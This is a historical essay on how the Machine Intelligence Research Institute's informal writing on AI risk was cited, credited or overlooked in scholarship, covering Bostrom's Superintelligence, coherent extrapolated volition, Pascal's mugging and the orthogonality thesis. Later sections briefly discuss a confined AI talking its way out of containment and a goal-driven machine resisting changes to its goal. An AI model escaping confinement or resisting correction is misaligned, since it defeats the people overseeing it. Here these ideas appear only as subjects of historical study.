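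Muehlhauser replied that a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had to build a movement before it could find either. He admitted that it lacked the publishing record and credibility of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford. His reply explains the low output reasonably well, but the institute had still spent more than a decade asking people to accept a very strong conclusion while producing little that an outside reviewer had checked.

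Allen's complaint about references was the most specific. He wrote that Yudkowsky "cites nothing more recent than 2004", although many books and articles had appeared since then, some with quite detailed designs for well-behaved machines. The latest of the 15 entries in the chapter's reference list is Hibbard's 2004 paper, but a footnote links to two web pages from the 2006 argument with Hibbard. Allen was therefore not strictly correct, but he was right that Yudkowsky had ignored the newer research.

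The chapter left out recent work on machine ethics mainly because it was old. Yudkowsky had drafted the original by 2006, and the 2012 version shortened it without updating it. Allen had a personal interest, because *Moral Machines*, which he co-wrote, was one of the books that had appeared in between, but it was reasonable of him to ask whether Yudkowsky thought any of this work was on the right track. A few newer references would not have changed the argument, but a paragraph on why machine ethics could not deal with a self-improving AI would have explained to specialists why Yudkowsky had left their work out.

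### Yudkowsky's essays and earlier research

Karnofsky had also read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, science and philosophy on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. He enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he thought they did not show that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, just as good essays on basketball would not show that their writer could play. He suspected that some admirers had not really tried to find out how much of the material was new.

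Muehlhauser posted part of an answer on 14 September 2012, although he did not present it as a reply to Karnofsky. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, set the essays beside academic research and sorted the matches by how likely readers were to have missed them:

- **Obvious matches.** The essays on evolution mostly cover what any good textbook covers. Those on errors of judgment report standard research by Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists, and the notion of "belief in belief" comes from Dennett.
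- **Less obvious matches.** On free will, Yudkowsky reaches ordinary compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine what they do. His theory of morality has much in common with those of the philosophers Frank Jackson and Peter Railton, and faces some of the same objections.
- **Work Yudkowsky had probably not seen.** This group includes an academic precursor of his decision theory, and several writings on intelligent machines from 1966 onwards. One is a paper from 2000 by Allen and others.

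Scholars and the institute both failed to credit earlier work. Allen complained that Yudkowsky had missed everything since 2004, and he could also have mentioned his own work from 2000.

On AI, Muehlhauser also listed Minsky, Schmidhuber, Moravec and Bostrom as authors whose relevant work Yudkowsky had "probably" read but not cited. Of everything on the list, these entries come closest to showing that the institute used others' work without credit, but they do not prove it. Muehlhauser was guessing about what Yudkowsky had read, and some of the shared ideas could have come from Good or Vinge, whom Yudkowsky did cite.

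Muehlhauser did not mean to belittle the essays, which he wrote contained "much original content". After readers objected, he added that most of the content was probably original. In the comments he said that nobody could get a theory of Friendly AI from Good, Minsky and Wallach alone. He did not think Yudkowsky should have spent his time looking up references. But he expected that without them, some readers would think LessWrong's views were stranger than they were, some would think the essays were more original than they were, and people who wanted to read further would have trouble finding the academic work.

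One reader promptly tweeted that the Sequences were "mostly not original". Yudkowsky objected strongly. He pointed out that he had named his sources where he reported standard science. In the philosophy, he thought Muehlhauser had matched conclusions that only looked alike. He argued that most of the substance was in the reasons for a conclusion, its exact form and what one did with it. He also complained that several of the cited works had come out after his essays. Muehlhauser answered that those were mostly recent summaries of older results, and that he could find only one whose content was almost entirely newer.

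Yudkowsky was right that a similar conclusion does not show that a work is unoriginal. But this did not settle whether the references mattered, and readers disagreed about that too. One reader with degrees in philosophy and psychology thought it made little difference to a newcomer whether 30 or 60 percent of the material was new, because hardly anyone would read the hundreds of scholarly books it drew together. Another complained that people on LessWrong regarded free will as solved based on a few essays that did not discuss the standard objections to compatibilism. Someone else argued that people who disagreed with Yudkowsky should not have to reinvent the philosophical debate to criticise him.

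The critics had the better case when the readers were scholars. A philosopher who wants to cite an essay needs to know which points are Yudkowsky's and whether someone has already answered them, while a newcomer can learn from it without knowing who thought of each point first. Muehlhauser could also point to Benja Fallenstein, a researcher who had arrived at an idea in decision theory after reading a paper Muehlhauser had linked to. Yudkowsky himself had praised the result as original research.

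One reader who had never read any of the Sequences wrote that the post made them less likely to start, and slightly less likely to donate to the institute. Another thought Muehlhauser should have given examples of what was new in the essays, since donors used the essays to judge Yudkowsky's ability.

### What the institute changed

By the time Karnofsky published his assessment, Muehlhauser had begun to change how the institute wrote. In his reply, he listed six "clarifying documents". Four were web texts, including an FAQ, and two were chapters for *Singularity Hypotheses*. In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", he and Anna Salamon set out the basic case in academic form. In the other chapter, he and Louie Helm argued that existing moral theories would have terrible results if a superintelligence followed them exactly. Yudkowsky's abridgement was the third chapter in the book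 by the institute's staff.

The institute's associates also paid more attention to other people's work, beginning with Muehlhauser's bibliography of AI risk. In a 2013 institute report with a very long reference list, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI. The journal *Physica Scripta* later published the report. The survey directly addressed Allen's complaint, because readers could see what the institute's associates thought of rival approaches.

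The institute also reissued older web texts in typeset editions, including *Creating Friendly AI* and the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. These editions were easier to cite because they had a publisher and page numbers, and scholars didn't have to worry that a blog might disappear. But no outside reviewer had assessed them. The new format may also have made *Creating Friendly AI* look more current than it was, as Yudkowsky had disowned it long before.

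In April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that the institute would put less effort into publicity and concentrate on mathematical research. It had already passed its rationality training to a separate organisation and its Summit to Singularity University. Together, these changes dealt with most of Karnofsky's complaint that the institute's activities did not match its goals.

The formal publications on MIRI's list averaged 1.5 a year up to 2012 and 5.5 a year in 2013 and 2014. But the number of the institute's own reports and drafts grew even faster, so formal publications fell from 58 percent of the list to 28 percent. Much of the new mathematics was therefore not formally published, at least at first.

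There is much less evidence that outside citations followed. In October 2014 su3su2u1, a Tumblr critic with a doctorate in physics, argued that they had not. Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* reproduces the dispute. The critic counted only six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in the institute's history, and said none of the papers was highly cited. The critic thought nobody in academia was paying attention, apart from an "echo chamber" in which the institute and Bostrom's group cited each other.

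The count of six looks too low, since the institute itself counted 13 works by the end of 2012. The critic may have left out book chapters and conference proceedings, which matter less to a physicist than journal articles. But even 13 works in 12 years is not many, and the critic gave no citation figures to support the claim about an echo chamber.

Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex and had done a few odd jobs for the institute, replied that it had only recently turned to mathematics and that small research fields always look inbred. He was then studying a psychiatric screening questionnaire, and nearly all the papers on it came from three or four teams that cited one another. Among those who cited the institute, he saw Bostrom often, but also Hutter, Yampolskiy and Goertzel.

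These names support the critic's case more than Alexander's. All four are insiders, and Goertzel had been the institute's director of research, so their citations do not show that the new papers had reached outsiders. Alexander's better example was Russell and Norvig's textbook, but it came out in 2009, before any of these changes.

It was also too early to tell, because a philosopher who read one of the Springer chapters in 2013 and wrote a reply might not have seen the reply in print until 2015. Allen's commentary is the clearest case of an outsider responding to the institute's newer publications. In 2011 he had dismissed Friendly AI in a few lines, and a year later he discussed Yudkowsky's argument point by point. But the book's editors had arranged for each side to read the other, and the chapter he discussed was the one Yudkowsky had barely changed since 2006.

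## Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a best-seller published by Oxford University Press, drew heavily on the institute's writing. In it, Bostrom asked what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people, and how their designers could avoid a catastrophe. In October 2014, in the dispute on Slate Star Codex about the institute's record, Scott Alexander described the book as based "at least in part" on the institute's research and ideas. His opponent answered that popular books "aren't the way to get researchers to notice you". The book has a long bibliography and more than 40 pages of endnotes, so readers can check what Bostrom used and how he used it.

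Bostrom cited the institute's work as someone with close ties to it. He had edited both of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapters and had written papers with Yudkowsky and with Carl Shulman. The 60 people he thanks in his acknowledgments for extensive discussions include Yudkowsky, Shulman, Anna Salamon and Benja Fallenstein, all of whom worked at the institute at some point. He also thanks 11 people for especially detailed comments, including Shulman again and Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director.

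Bostrom adds that he tried to be "somewhat diligent" with his references but that the influences on the book were "too many to fully document". The references therefore probably understate how much the institute's staff and the other people on his list influenced the book. The remark does not connect any particular idea with a person, so it is not evidence of uncredited use.

### The bibliography

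The bibliography has 469 entries. Eight are reports that the institute published itself: five by Yudkowsky, two by Shulman and one by Peter de Blanc. Another eight come from the two blogs.

| Kind of entry | Entries | Share of 469 |
|---|---|---|
| Institute reports | 8 | 1.7% |
| LessWrong | 6 | 1.3% |
| Overcoming Bias | 2 | 0.4% |
| Total | 16 | 3.4% |

Only one of the blog items is by a member of the institute's staff, a 2008 post by Yudkowsky. The two from Overcoming Bias are by Robin Hanson and Bostrom. One of the LessWrong items is a comment by Holden Karnofsky, a critic of the institute. Another is a comment by David Dalrymple, a doctoral student who expected to finish his work on the nervous system of a tiny worm within two or three years. Alexander Kruel contributed a wiki page of interviews with AI researchers and a post that Bostrom cites for another researcher's definition of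 human-level AI. The remaining LessWrong item is Wei Dai's post on decision theory.

But the eight reports leave out much of what the institute's staff wrote. Yudkowsky is the sole author of nine entries: five institute reports, two chapters from outside publishers, the blog post, and the page on his personal website about the AI-box experiment. Yudkowsky, Shulman, Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote or co-wrote 19 of the 469 entries, or about 4 percent, compared with 35 for Bostrom.

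Several entries would confuse anyone who tried to trace them:

- Seven of the eight reports date from 2001 to 2011, but all of them appear under the name the institute adopted in 2013. Bostrom also gives San Francisco as the place of publication for *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and for the 2004 document on coherent extrapolated volition, although the institute was in Atlanta until 2005. He probably took these details from the reissued editions.
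- Yudkowsky's blog post is dated December 2008, two months before LessWrong existed. It presumably appeared first on Overcoming Bias, where he and Hanson were arguing at the time.
- The chapter by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm appears under its draft title, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics".
- For Yudkowsky's 2011 paper on complex values, the entry is for the institute's version, so Springer's citation count probably misses it.

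The informal sources would not have stood out in the book's bibliography, where at least 14 other entries are unpublished manuscripts and two are Wikipedia articles.

The number of entries is also a poor guide to how much Bostrom used an author. Hanson has 11 entries and Yudkowsky has nine, but the index lists only two pages of the main text for Hanson and 11 for Yudkowsky. Six of the pages listed for Yudkowsky are about one document.

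### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) proposes that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Bostrom comes to this proposal by asking which goal we should give a superintelligence if we could give it any goal. He thinks we would probably choose badly. In a survey of philosophers, the most popular of the main ethical theories had the support of only about 26 percent, so most philosophers must be wrong. Earlier generations accepted slavery and watched executions by torture for fun, and our own moral views may contain mistakes just as serious. Even someone who had found the right theory would need to get the details right. If only pleasure matters, for instance, they would still have to decide whether two identical copies of a happy brain contain twice as much pleasure as one.

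He therefore favours what he calls indirect normativity. The designers describe how to find the right goal, and the superintelligence, which is better at thinking than they are, works out what it is. Bostrom treats Yudkowsky's proposal as the main example of this approach. He quotes its definition in full, calls it a "rather poetic prescription", and explains it phrase by phrase:

- To have "thought faster" is to be smarter and to have thought things through more.
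- To have "grown up farther together" is to have learned and improved ourselves in suitable contact with one another.
- Our wishes "converge" where the AI can predict them with fairly high confidence. Where it can't, it should do nothing.
- Our wishes "cohere" where people broadly agree, although a few people's strong, clear wishes might outweigh the weak and muddled wishes of a majority. The AI should need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer everyone towards one.
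- Our wishes also affect how the AI works out our wishes. An alcoholic who wants a drink may also want not to want it, and may prefer the AI to ignore the first desire.

Bostrom hedges several of these readings with phrases such as "seems to mean". This is a little odd, because he had talked at length with Yudkowsky and could presumably have asked him.

Bostrom also connects many of the ideas to precursors in philosophy, a connection the institute's critics had found missing. The main precursors are theories that define "good" or "right" by what a perfectly informed and impartial observer would judge. In his endnotes he names David Lewis, Peter Railton and Henry Sidgwick, and in an earlier note he credits a 1982 article by I. J. Good with foreshadowing some of the approach. He does not mention his own, quite similar suggestion of 2003 in his notes on the proposal.

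Yudkowsky had offered seven arguments for the proposal. Bostrom thinks three of them make the same point, that any explicit list of rules would have consequences its authors did not intend. He keeps the other four separate:

- The proposal leaves room for moral progress, whereas a fixed code would preserve our present mistakes forever.
- It saves a small group of programmers from having to decide humanity's future by themselves.
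- It gives people less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist. Neither would accept a compromise, but both might accept the proposal, because each expects that people who were wiser and better informed would come round to his view.
- It lets humanity stay in charge. The AI would carry out the procedure once and then replace itself with whatever people turned out to want, which could be a watchful guardian, a world government or nothing at all.

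One objection is that the AI would have to blend so many ways of life that the result would please nobody, like a meal made by mixing everyone's favourite dishes. Bostrom answers that the AI acts only where people's wishes agree. People who disagree about cooking can still agree that food should not be poisonous. This answers the objection well, but it also means the AI would do very little if people turned out to agree on very little.

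Bill Hibbard had raised a closely related doubt in 2005 about whether people's extrapolated wishes would converge. Bostrom credits the objection about blending to a conversation with the philosopher Rebecca Roache, and the only work by Hibbard in his bibliography is a 2011 paper on measuring intelligence. Hibbard's critique was on a university web page, so Bostrom may never have seen it. Many readers would also come up with the doubt on their own.

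Bostrom's own criticisms go deeper. He asks whose wishes should count, and considers embryos, patients with severe dementia, the dead, future people, animals and digital minds. Starting with the adults alive at the time would be simple, and they could choose to extend their concern to others. But if the AI acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority might block protection for animals or digital minds, and he thinks the result could be "morally rotten". He also does not accept that the proposal removes all reason to fight. A group could still try to increase its share of the future by excluding other people, or might attack a rival's project because it doubted that the rival's AI would work as advertised.

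Bostrom then compares Yudkowsky's proposal with alternatives. One is an AI that aims to do what is morally right. This would settle whose wishes count, and would protect us if our improved wishes turned out to be cruel. But if the true moral theory requires producing as much pleasure as possible, the AI might turn all the matter it could reach into machinery for producing pleasure, killing everyone. Bostrom would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for people and other animals, and leave the other hundred billion or so galaxies to the machinery. Another option is an AI that does what humanity's extrapolated wishes favour, as long as it is morally permissible. He also considers telling the AI to do what we mean, but finds that spelling this out leads back to something like Yudkowsky's proposal.

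Bostrom's discussion is one of the most thorough that any of the institute's documents received before 2015. Yudkowsky had presented the proposal as a sketch, and Bostrom turned it into one option among several that philosophers could compare. Although the document had not been formally published, he treated it with the same care as the philosophical books he cited beside it.

### The seed AI design

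A seed AI is a fairly simple system that improves itself until it is far more capable than what its programmers wrote. Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with the term. The difficulty is giving such a system the right goal at the start, when it is too primitive to understand that goal.

Bostrom explains one possible answer, value learning, with the example of a sealed envelope. Someone writes down a set of values, seals them in the envelope, and tells the AI to bring about whatever the letter describes. The AI has to guess what the letter contains, but it can improve its guess by studying people. It also has a reason to be cautious, because destroying humanity might permanently ruin its chance of doing what the letter asks.

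In the formal version, the AI estimates, for each action, how likely each possible world is, given its evidence and that action. It scores each world on every candidate set of values and multiplies each score by the probability that those values are the right ones. It then adds up the results, weighted by how likely each world is, and chooses the action with the highest total.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the letter is about reducing suffering and a 30 percent chance that it is about profits. Pursuing the right goal earns 10 points and pursuing the wrong one earns nothing. If the AI starts reducing suffering straight away, it will average 7 points. If it first finds out what the letter says, it loses 1 point but always pursues the right goal, which leaves 9, so it will investigate before it acts.

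Yudkowsky's design appears in a separate box headed "An AI that wants to be friendly". The unknown quantity is friendliness instead of a letter. The AI starts out knowing only that friendliness is a property its programmers are trying to describe, and it tries to learn more. The programmers help with statements such as "misleading the programmers is unfriendly". The AI gives these a high probability but does not treat them as true by definition, so it can drop one that turns out to be wrong. It also tries to follow what the programmers meant, not only the words they used. It should correct their typing errors and, ideally, deeper misunderstandings too.

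Bostrom's account is clear and sympathetic, but his source is *Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky had disowned by 2006. Bostrom begins with "Yudkowsky has tried to describe", which makes it sound like work in progress, and only the endnote gives the date, 2001. He may have thought the idea was still sound even if Yudkowsky no longer did, but a sentence on Yudkowsky's change of view would have helped readers. Chalmers had included one about Yudkowsky's 1996 essay.

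Bostrom does not claim that the design solves the problem. His formula has a term for the rule that decides which values are right, but nobody knew how to write that rule as a program. Even referring to the letter is difficult, because an AI that took "the letter" to mean whatever the paper said at any time could replace the text with an easier goal, such as that every whole number should have a larger one. Bostrom concludes that value learning is promising but that it is "not yet known" how to use it to give an AI human values. Hibbard had pointed out much the same gap in 2003, and Bostrom, a careful and sympathetic reader of the document, still found it open in 2014.

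### The growth argument

In his fourth chapter, Bostrom replaces Yudkowsky's analogies for a fast takeoff, such as the nuclear chain reaction, with an equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the "optimization power" applied to it (the amount of skilled design effort) divided by its "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve).

The equation lets Bostrom discuss effort and difficulty separately. Effort is likely to rise, first because a promising project attracts money and researchers, and later because the system can work on itself. Difficulty might fall around the human level for several reasons. For example, a program that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read as fast as a computer could read the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A successful project could also buy more computers, but better algorithms are harder to predict.

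In one of the two cases Bostrom works through, the difficulty of improving a system stays constant and the system does all the work on itself, so its ability doubles at regular intervals. He says in an endnote that Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post has a similar example.

In the other case, the system becomes easier to improve as it becomes more capable. While people do all the work, its ability doubles every 18 months. Once the system contributes as much as people do, the next three doublings take 7.5, about 4.7 and about 2.7 months. Mathematically, its ability becomes infinite 18 months after its contribution first equals theirs, much as computer speed did in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. Bostrom adds that physical limits would prevent this and that both cases are only illustrations.

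Bostrom credits Yudkowsky much more prominently for another point, quoting a long passage from the Oxford chapter that compares the village idiot with Einstein. Yudkowsky argues there that because people exaggerate the gap between the two, they may dismiss an AI as "dumb" while it progresses past mice and chimpanzees, then be astonished when it goes from idiot to Einstein within a month. Bostrom uses this to suggest that we underestimate improvements in systems below the human level, and so overestimate how hard further improvements will be.

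This is a reasonable use of the passage, but Bostrom goes further in the caption to a diagram based on it. He writes that building a machine as smart as the village idiot will "almost certainly" be harder than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human. The passage does not establish this, because how close two minds look depends on the scale one chooses, as Hutter had shown with his chess example in 2012, and a short distance on a diagram may still take a lot of work to cover. On the same page Bostrom writes that it is "difficult to predict" how hard it will be to improve the algorithms of the first roughly human-level AI, which fits his evidence better.

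Bostrom is less generous with the institute's own reports on the subject. In the endnote to the quotation, he calls Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) "a more recent discussion" without saying what it argues, although its title suggests it covers the same question as his chapter. In another note, he groups a 2009 working paper by Salamon with papers by Hanson and the economist Garett Jones, which apply theories of economic growth to machine intelligence. He thinks the theory is too poorly developed to give reliable forecasts and that such work is more useful as a source of concepts.

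Bostrom's conclusion is close to Yudkowsky's but more cautious. He thinks a takeoff lasting anywhere from minutes to years is more likely than a slower one, which he can't rule out. His equation does not prove this, and he admits that it is "merely qualitative" until someone finds a way to measure its terms. But it improves on the chain reaction analogy because a critic can say which of its two quantities Bostrom has misjudged.

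### A passing citation

The clearest example of a passing citation to an institute report is Bostrom's citation of Shulman's *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks* (2010). In the chapter on strategy, one endnote reads only "Cf. Shulman (2010a)". The note before it is about whether people would prefer one star to a tiny chance of a whole galaxy, and the note after it is about the ethics of an infinite universe. Bostrom doesn't say how the report is relevant, what Shulman argued, or whether he agreed with it.

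Bostrom cites Shulman's other 2010 report, on whole brain emulation, with an equally brief "Cf." in the notes on controlling groups of emulations (working copies of human minds in software). But the index also lists Shulman for the three pages on "superorganisms", a word from the report's title, so Bostrom probably discusses the report in more detail there. Someone who classified citations from the endnotes alone could easily count this one as passing.

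### A reviewer's view

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), which he first submitted in September 2014. He thought Bostrom's book was by far the best work on the subject to date, although he found its policy advice rather abstract.

Brundage mentions Yudkowsky once in his review, for the comparison between the village idiot and Einstein. He never names the institute, cites none of its reports, and does not discuss coherent extrapolated volition or the seed AI design. His examples of earlier work are Omohundro's paper on AI drives, the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* and a book by the journalist James Barrat. He does not mention that the institute's staff had written three chapters of the collection.

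Brundage also explains two theses that Bostrom presents: the orthogonality thesis, and the claim that AIs with very different goals would all try to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro had argued for much of the second thesis in 2007. Brundage cites Omohundro's paper elsewhere in the review but doesn't connect it with that thesis.

These omissions are understandable in a four-page review, and one review can't show what academic reviewers in general noticed. The institute was also easy to miss in Bostrom's book. He names Yudkowsky in the main text when he uses Yudkowsky's ideas, but the index has no entry for the institute or for Friendly AI. A reviewer would have to check the publishers in the bibliography to see how many of the sources were the institute's own reports.

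Brundage did cite informal sources, however. Two of the three critics he cites on the idea of an intelligence explosion made their arguments on blogs. In a July 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place where one project could improve it much faster than the rest of the world. In an October post on LessWrong, the researcher Katja Grace questioned the point at which an AI would begin to do most of the work of improving itself. According to Brundage, she found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. The third critic, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had told Popular Science that AI might run into a wall of complexity that also limits human brains.

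Grace's objection is the most useful of the three because it tests a part of Bostrom's equation. If extra effort does little to speed up progress, a machine that adds its own effort may not cause an intelligence explosion. Grace had also commented on a draft of Brundage's review, and Bostrom had thanked her in his book, so her post did not come entirely from outside this small circle. But the journal sent the review to two anonymous referees and published it with the references to both blogs.

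## Ideas that reached scholarship under other names or without credit

Brundage did not mention the institute in his review, although Bostrom had cited its work. An idea can also lose its source one step earlier, if the first scholar to use it leaves out the credit. To show that this happened, a historian needs evidence of four things:

- The informal text is older than the scholarly one.
- The scholar had read it, or had heard its argument from someone.
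- The two texts share some specific detail, and not only a general conclusion.
- The scholar gives no credit in the text, the notes or the acknowledgments.

Chalmers supplied most of this evidence himself when he apologised for not citing Dennett's 1978 essay. Nobody seems to have made a similar admission about the institute's writing, so a missing citation may have other explanations. Two people can have the same idea independently, or can both get it from an older author such as Good or Hume. Credit can also stop at an intermediary. If one philosopher cites a blog post in a journal article and later philosophers cite only the article, the blogger soon disappears from the reference lists, even though all of them may be citing correctly.

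Bostrom is involved in four of the five cases below. He knew Yudkowsky and wrote a chapter with him, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, about the moral status of machines and how to make sure that very intelligent ones do good. This shows that Bostrom could have got an idea from Yudkowsky, but it proves little, because ideas could also have passed the other way. People who talk often may not remember which of them thought of something first.

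### Pascal's mugging

In October 2007 Yudkowsky posted *Pascal's Mugging* on Overcoming Bias. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

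The stranger is almost certainly lying. But someone who maximises expected value multiplies how bad an outcome would be by its probability, and Yudkowsky argued that the probability would not be small enough to cancel a number this large. He was thinking of an AI that used Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which each extra bit in the shortest description of a hypothesis halves its probability. In an invented example, describing a world in which the stranger can kill 3^^3 people takes 1,000 bits, and adding another arrow takes ten more. The ten bits make the hypothesis about a thousand times less probable, but the number of deaths rises from 7.6 trillion to a number with more digits than the universe has atoms. The AI would therefore take the threat more seriously as the threatened number of deaths grew.

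Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the problem in 2006 with three people, including Peter de Blanc, and had no solution that satisfied him. He considered assigning lower probability to hypotheses that required a great deal of computation. But an AI that reasoned this way might conclude that the galaxies were tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation. He ended by inviting any analytic philosophers who read the blog to try to solve the problem.

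Two years later, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned the puzzle into a three-page dialogue for the philosophy journal Analysis. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal refuses, because the more money the mugger promises, the less likely he is to have it. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he would keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet holds ten livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. By Pascal's own figures, the offer is worth 100 happy days on average and the wallet only one, so he hands it over.

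Bostrom acknowledges the puzzle's history only in a footnote at the end. He writes that "various people" had recently discussed related scenarios informally and that Yudkowsky "named the problem" in a post on Overcoming Bias, and he gives the post's web address. He also thanks Toby Ord and Rebecca Roache for comments.

The footnote is accurate but omits that Yudkowsky had also explained the problem in detail and asked philosophers to solve it. Bostrom may have been cautious because he had heard versions of the puzzle from other people. He also changed the puzzle. The LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, which a person could defeat by resolving never to give in to blackmail. Bostrom's mugger offers a reward, so that solution does not apply. Bostrom also removed Solomonoff induction and AI, which made the puzzle easier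 for philosophers to discuss.

The footnote names the author, the blog and the post, so this is almost certainly credited use, though the credit is limited.

Later philosophers mostly start from Bostrom's article. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger in a pub who says that buying him a pint might save humanity from a plague, and contrasts this with "Bostrom's original". A footnote credits Yudkowsky with coining the term "on the Less Wrong forums", but his post predates LessWrong, which did not exist until 2009. LessWrong now hosts the post, so Balfour probably found it there.

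Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, also use the scene from Bostrom's 2009 article, and he is the only person named in their keywords. Their mugger says he started making such deals in public "almost 15 years ago", which fits that article better than Yudkowsky's 2007 post. They argue that Pascal can ignore a tiny chance of a vast reward if many other possible muggers he hasn't met might reward him just as well for keeping his wallet. Yudkowsky had considered a similar reply in 2007, but worried that the probabilities would not exactly cancel out. Hiller and Hasan model their reply on a much older objection to Pascal's Wager, that there are many possible gods, so the similarity isn't evidence that they borrowed from him.

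### The independence of intelligence from goals

The institute's staff often argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Yudkowsky's example of giant cheesecakes was meant to show that we can't infer an AI's goals from its abilities. Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis in "The Superintelligent Will", a 2012 article in Minds and Machines. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and the thesis is that if intelligence and final goals were the two axes of a graph, a mind could be at more or less any point on it.

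Bostrom had made the claim long before he named it. In a 2003 paper he wrote that artificial intellects "need not have humanlike motives" and that one might have a goal that was "completely arbitrary". He cited *Creating Friendly AI* elsewhere in the paper, so he knew Yudkowsky's early work on the subject, but he gave no source for this claim.

Chalmers may have thought the idea too familiar to need a citation. In the eighteenth century Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Chalmers treated the question as part of an old dispute between Hume and Kant. Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If he was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion might also produce a "morality explosion". But designers would then find it harder to control the values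 of later machines, which might decide that the values they were given are irrational and reject them.

Chalmers found Hume's view common in discussions of AI but cited no source. In a footnote he added that people who write about values in AI tend to assume a system with separate parts for reasoning and for goals. He doubted that all AIs would be built that way, or that humans are. He was describing the whole field, which included Omohundro and Bostrom as well as Yudkowsky. A citation would have helped readers, but the lack of one does not show that he took the idea from any one of them.

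Yudkowsky himself mentioned Hume when he explained the thesis in a podcast, which MIRI transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He also gave his own argument. Suppose a visitor from another dimension offered humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it made. People could work out how to make a great many, and they would still grow food and do research in the meantime. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could follow the same plans just as competently. This goes further than Hume, because it gives a reason to think that a mind with a pointless goal need not be defective in other ways. If a scholar used this argument before 2015 without naming Yudkowsky, and demonstrably got it from him, that would count as uncredited use.

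On the podcast, Yudkowsky said he thought Bostrom had named the thesis, and he had a small objection to the name. If a human became more intelligent, their values might well change, so intelligence and values are not independent in every mind.

We can be fairly confident that the best explanation here is a shared older source. Bostrom's conversations with Yudkowsky probably influenced how he stated the thesis, but the general idea appears in Hume, Bostrom's 2003 paper and the institute's texts, and nobody could now separate their effects.

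### Confining an AI

Two journal articles in 2012 discussed how to confine an AI, the subject of Yudkowsky's 2002 web page on the AI-box experiment. One was Yampolskiy's reply to Chalmers on the leakproof singularity. The other was "Thinking Inside the Box", by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, all then at Oxford. They discussed what they called an Oracle AI, a machine that does nothing in the world except answer questions, and how people might control and use it safely.

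Both groups of authors could easily have known about the page. Yampolskiy was replying to the part of Chalmers's article that cites it, and Bostrom had cited it in 2003.

But the general idea predates the page, since Lampson wrote about confining programs in 1973. The worry that a confined AI would persuade people to release it was also in print before 2002. In his 1993 essay on the singularity, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over what felt like years, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would also set him free. Yudkowsky had read Vinge, and Bostrom cites the same essay in his 2003 paper.

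The page added Yudkowsky's role-playing games, in which one person had apparently talked his way out of simulated confinement, as Vinge had imagined a far faster mind doing. Scholars who used the games, such as Bostrom and Chalmers, generally credited them to Yudkowsky. An author who wrote only about confinement in general would not have owed him a citation.

There is no good evidence of uncredited use here, and confidence can be high because scholars credited the part of the page that was new. Later writers on computer security may have cited the journal articles without looking at the page, but in that case they were crediting an intermediate source.

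### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser may be the best-known thought experiment about the dangers of AI. In it, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible destroys humanity because it needs the resources. Both Bostrom and Yudkowsky have a claim to the idea, and the dated texts do not show which of them thought of it first.

Bostrom's version is in his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, where he gives paperclips as an example of an arbitrary goal and says that a machine pursuing it "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". He returns to the example when discussing how well-meaning programmers might make a serious mistake in designing a goal system. The machine starts turning the Earth, and then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". Bostrom names no source for the example.

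Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips slightly before Bostrom's paper appeared. On 11 March 2003, he wrote of a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" in a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would transform human life. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Germany that began in late July, and it was on his website by early August.

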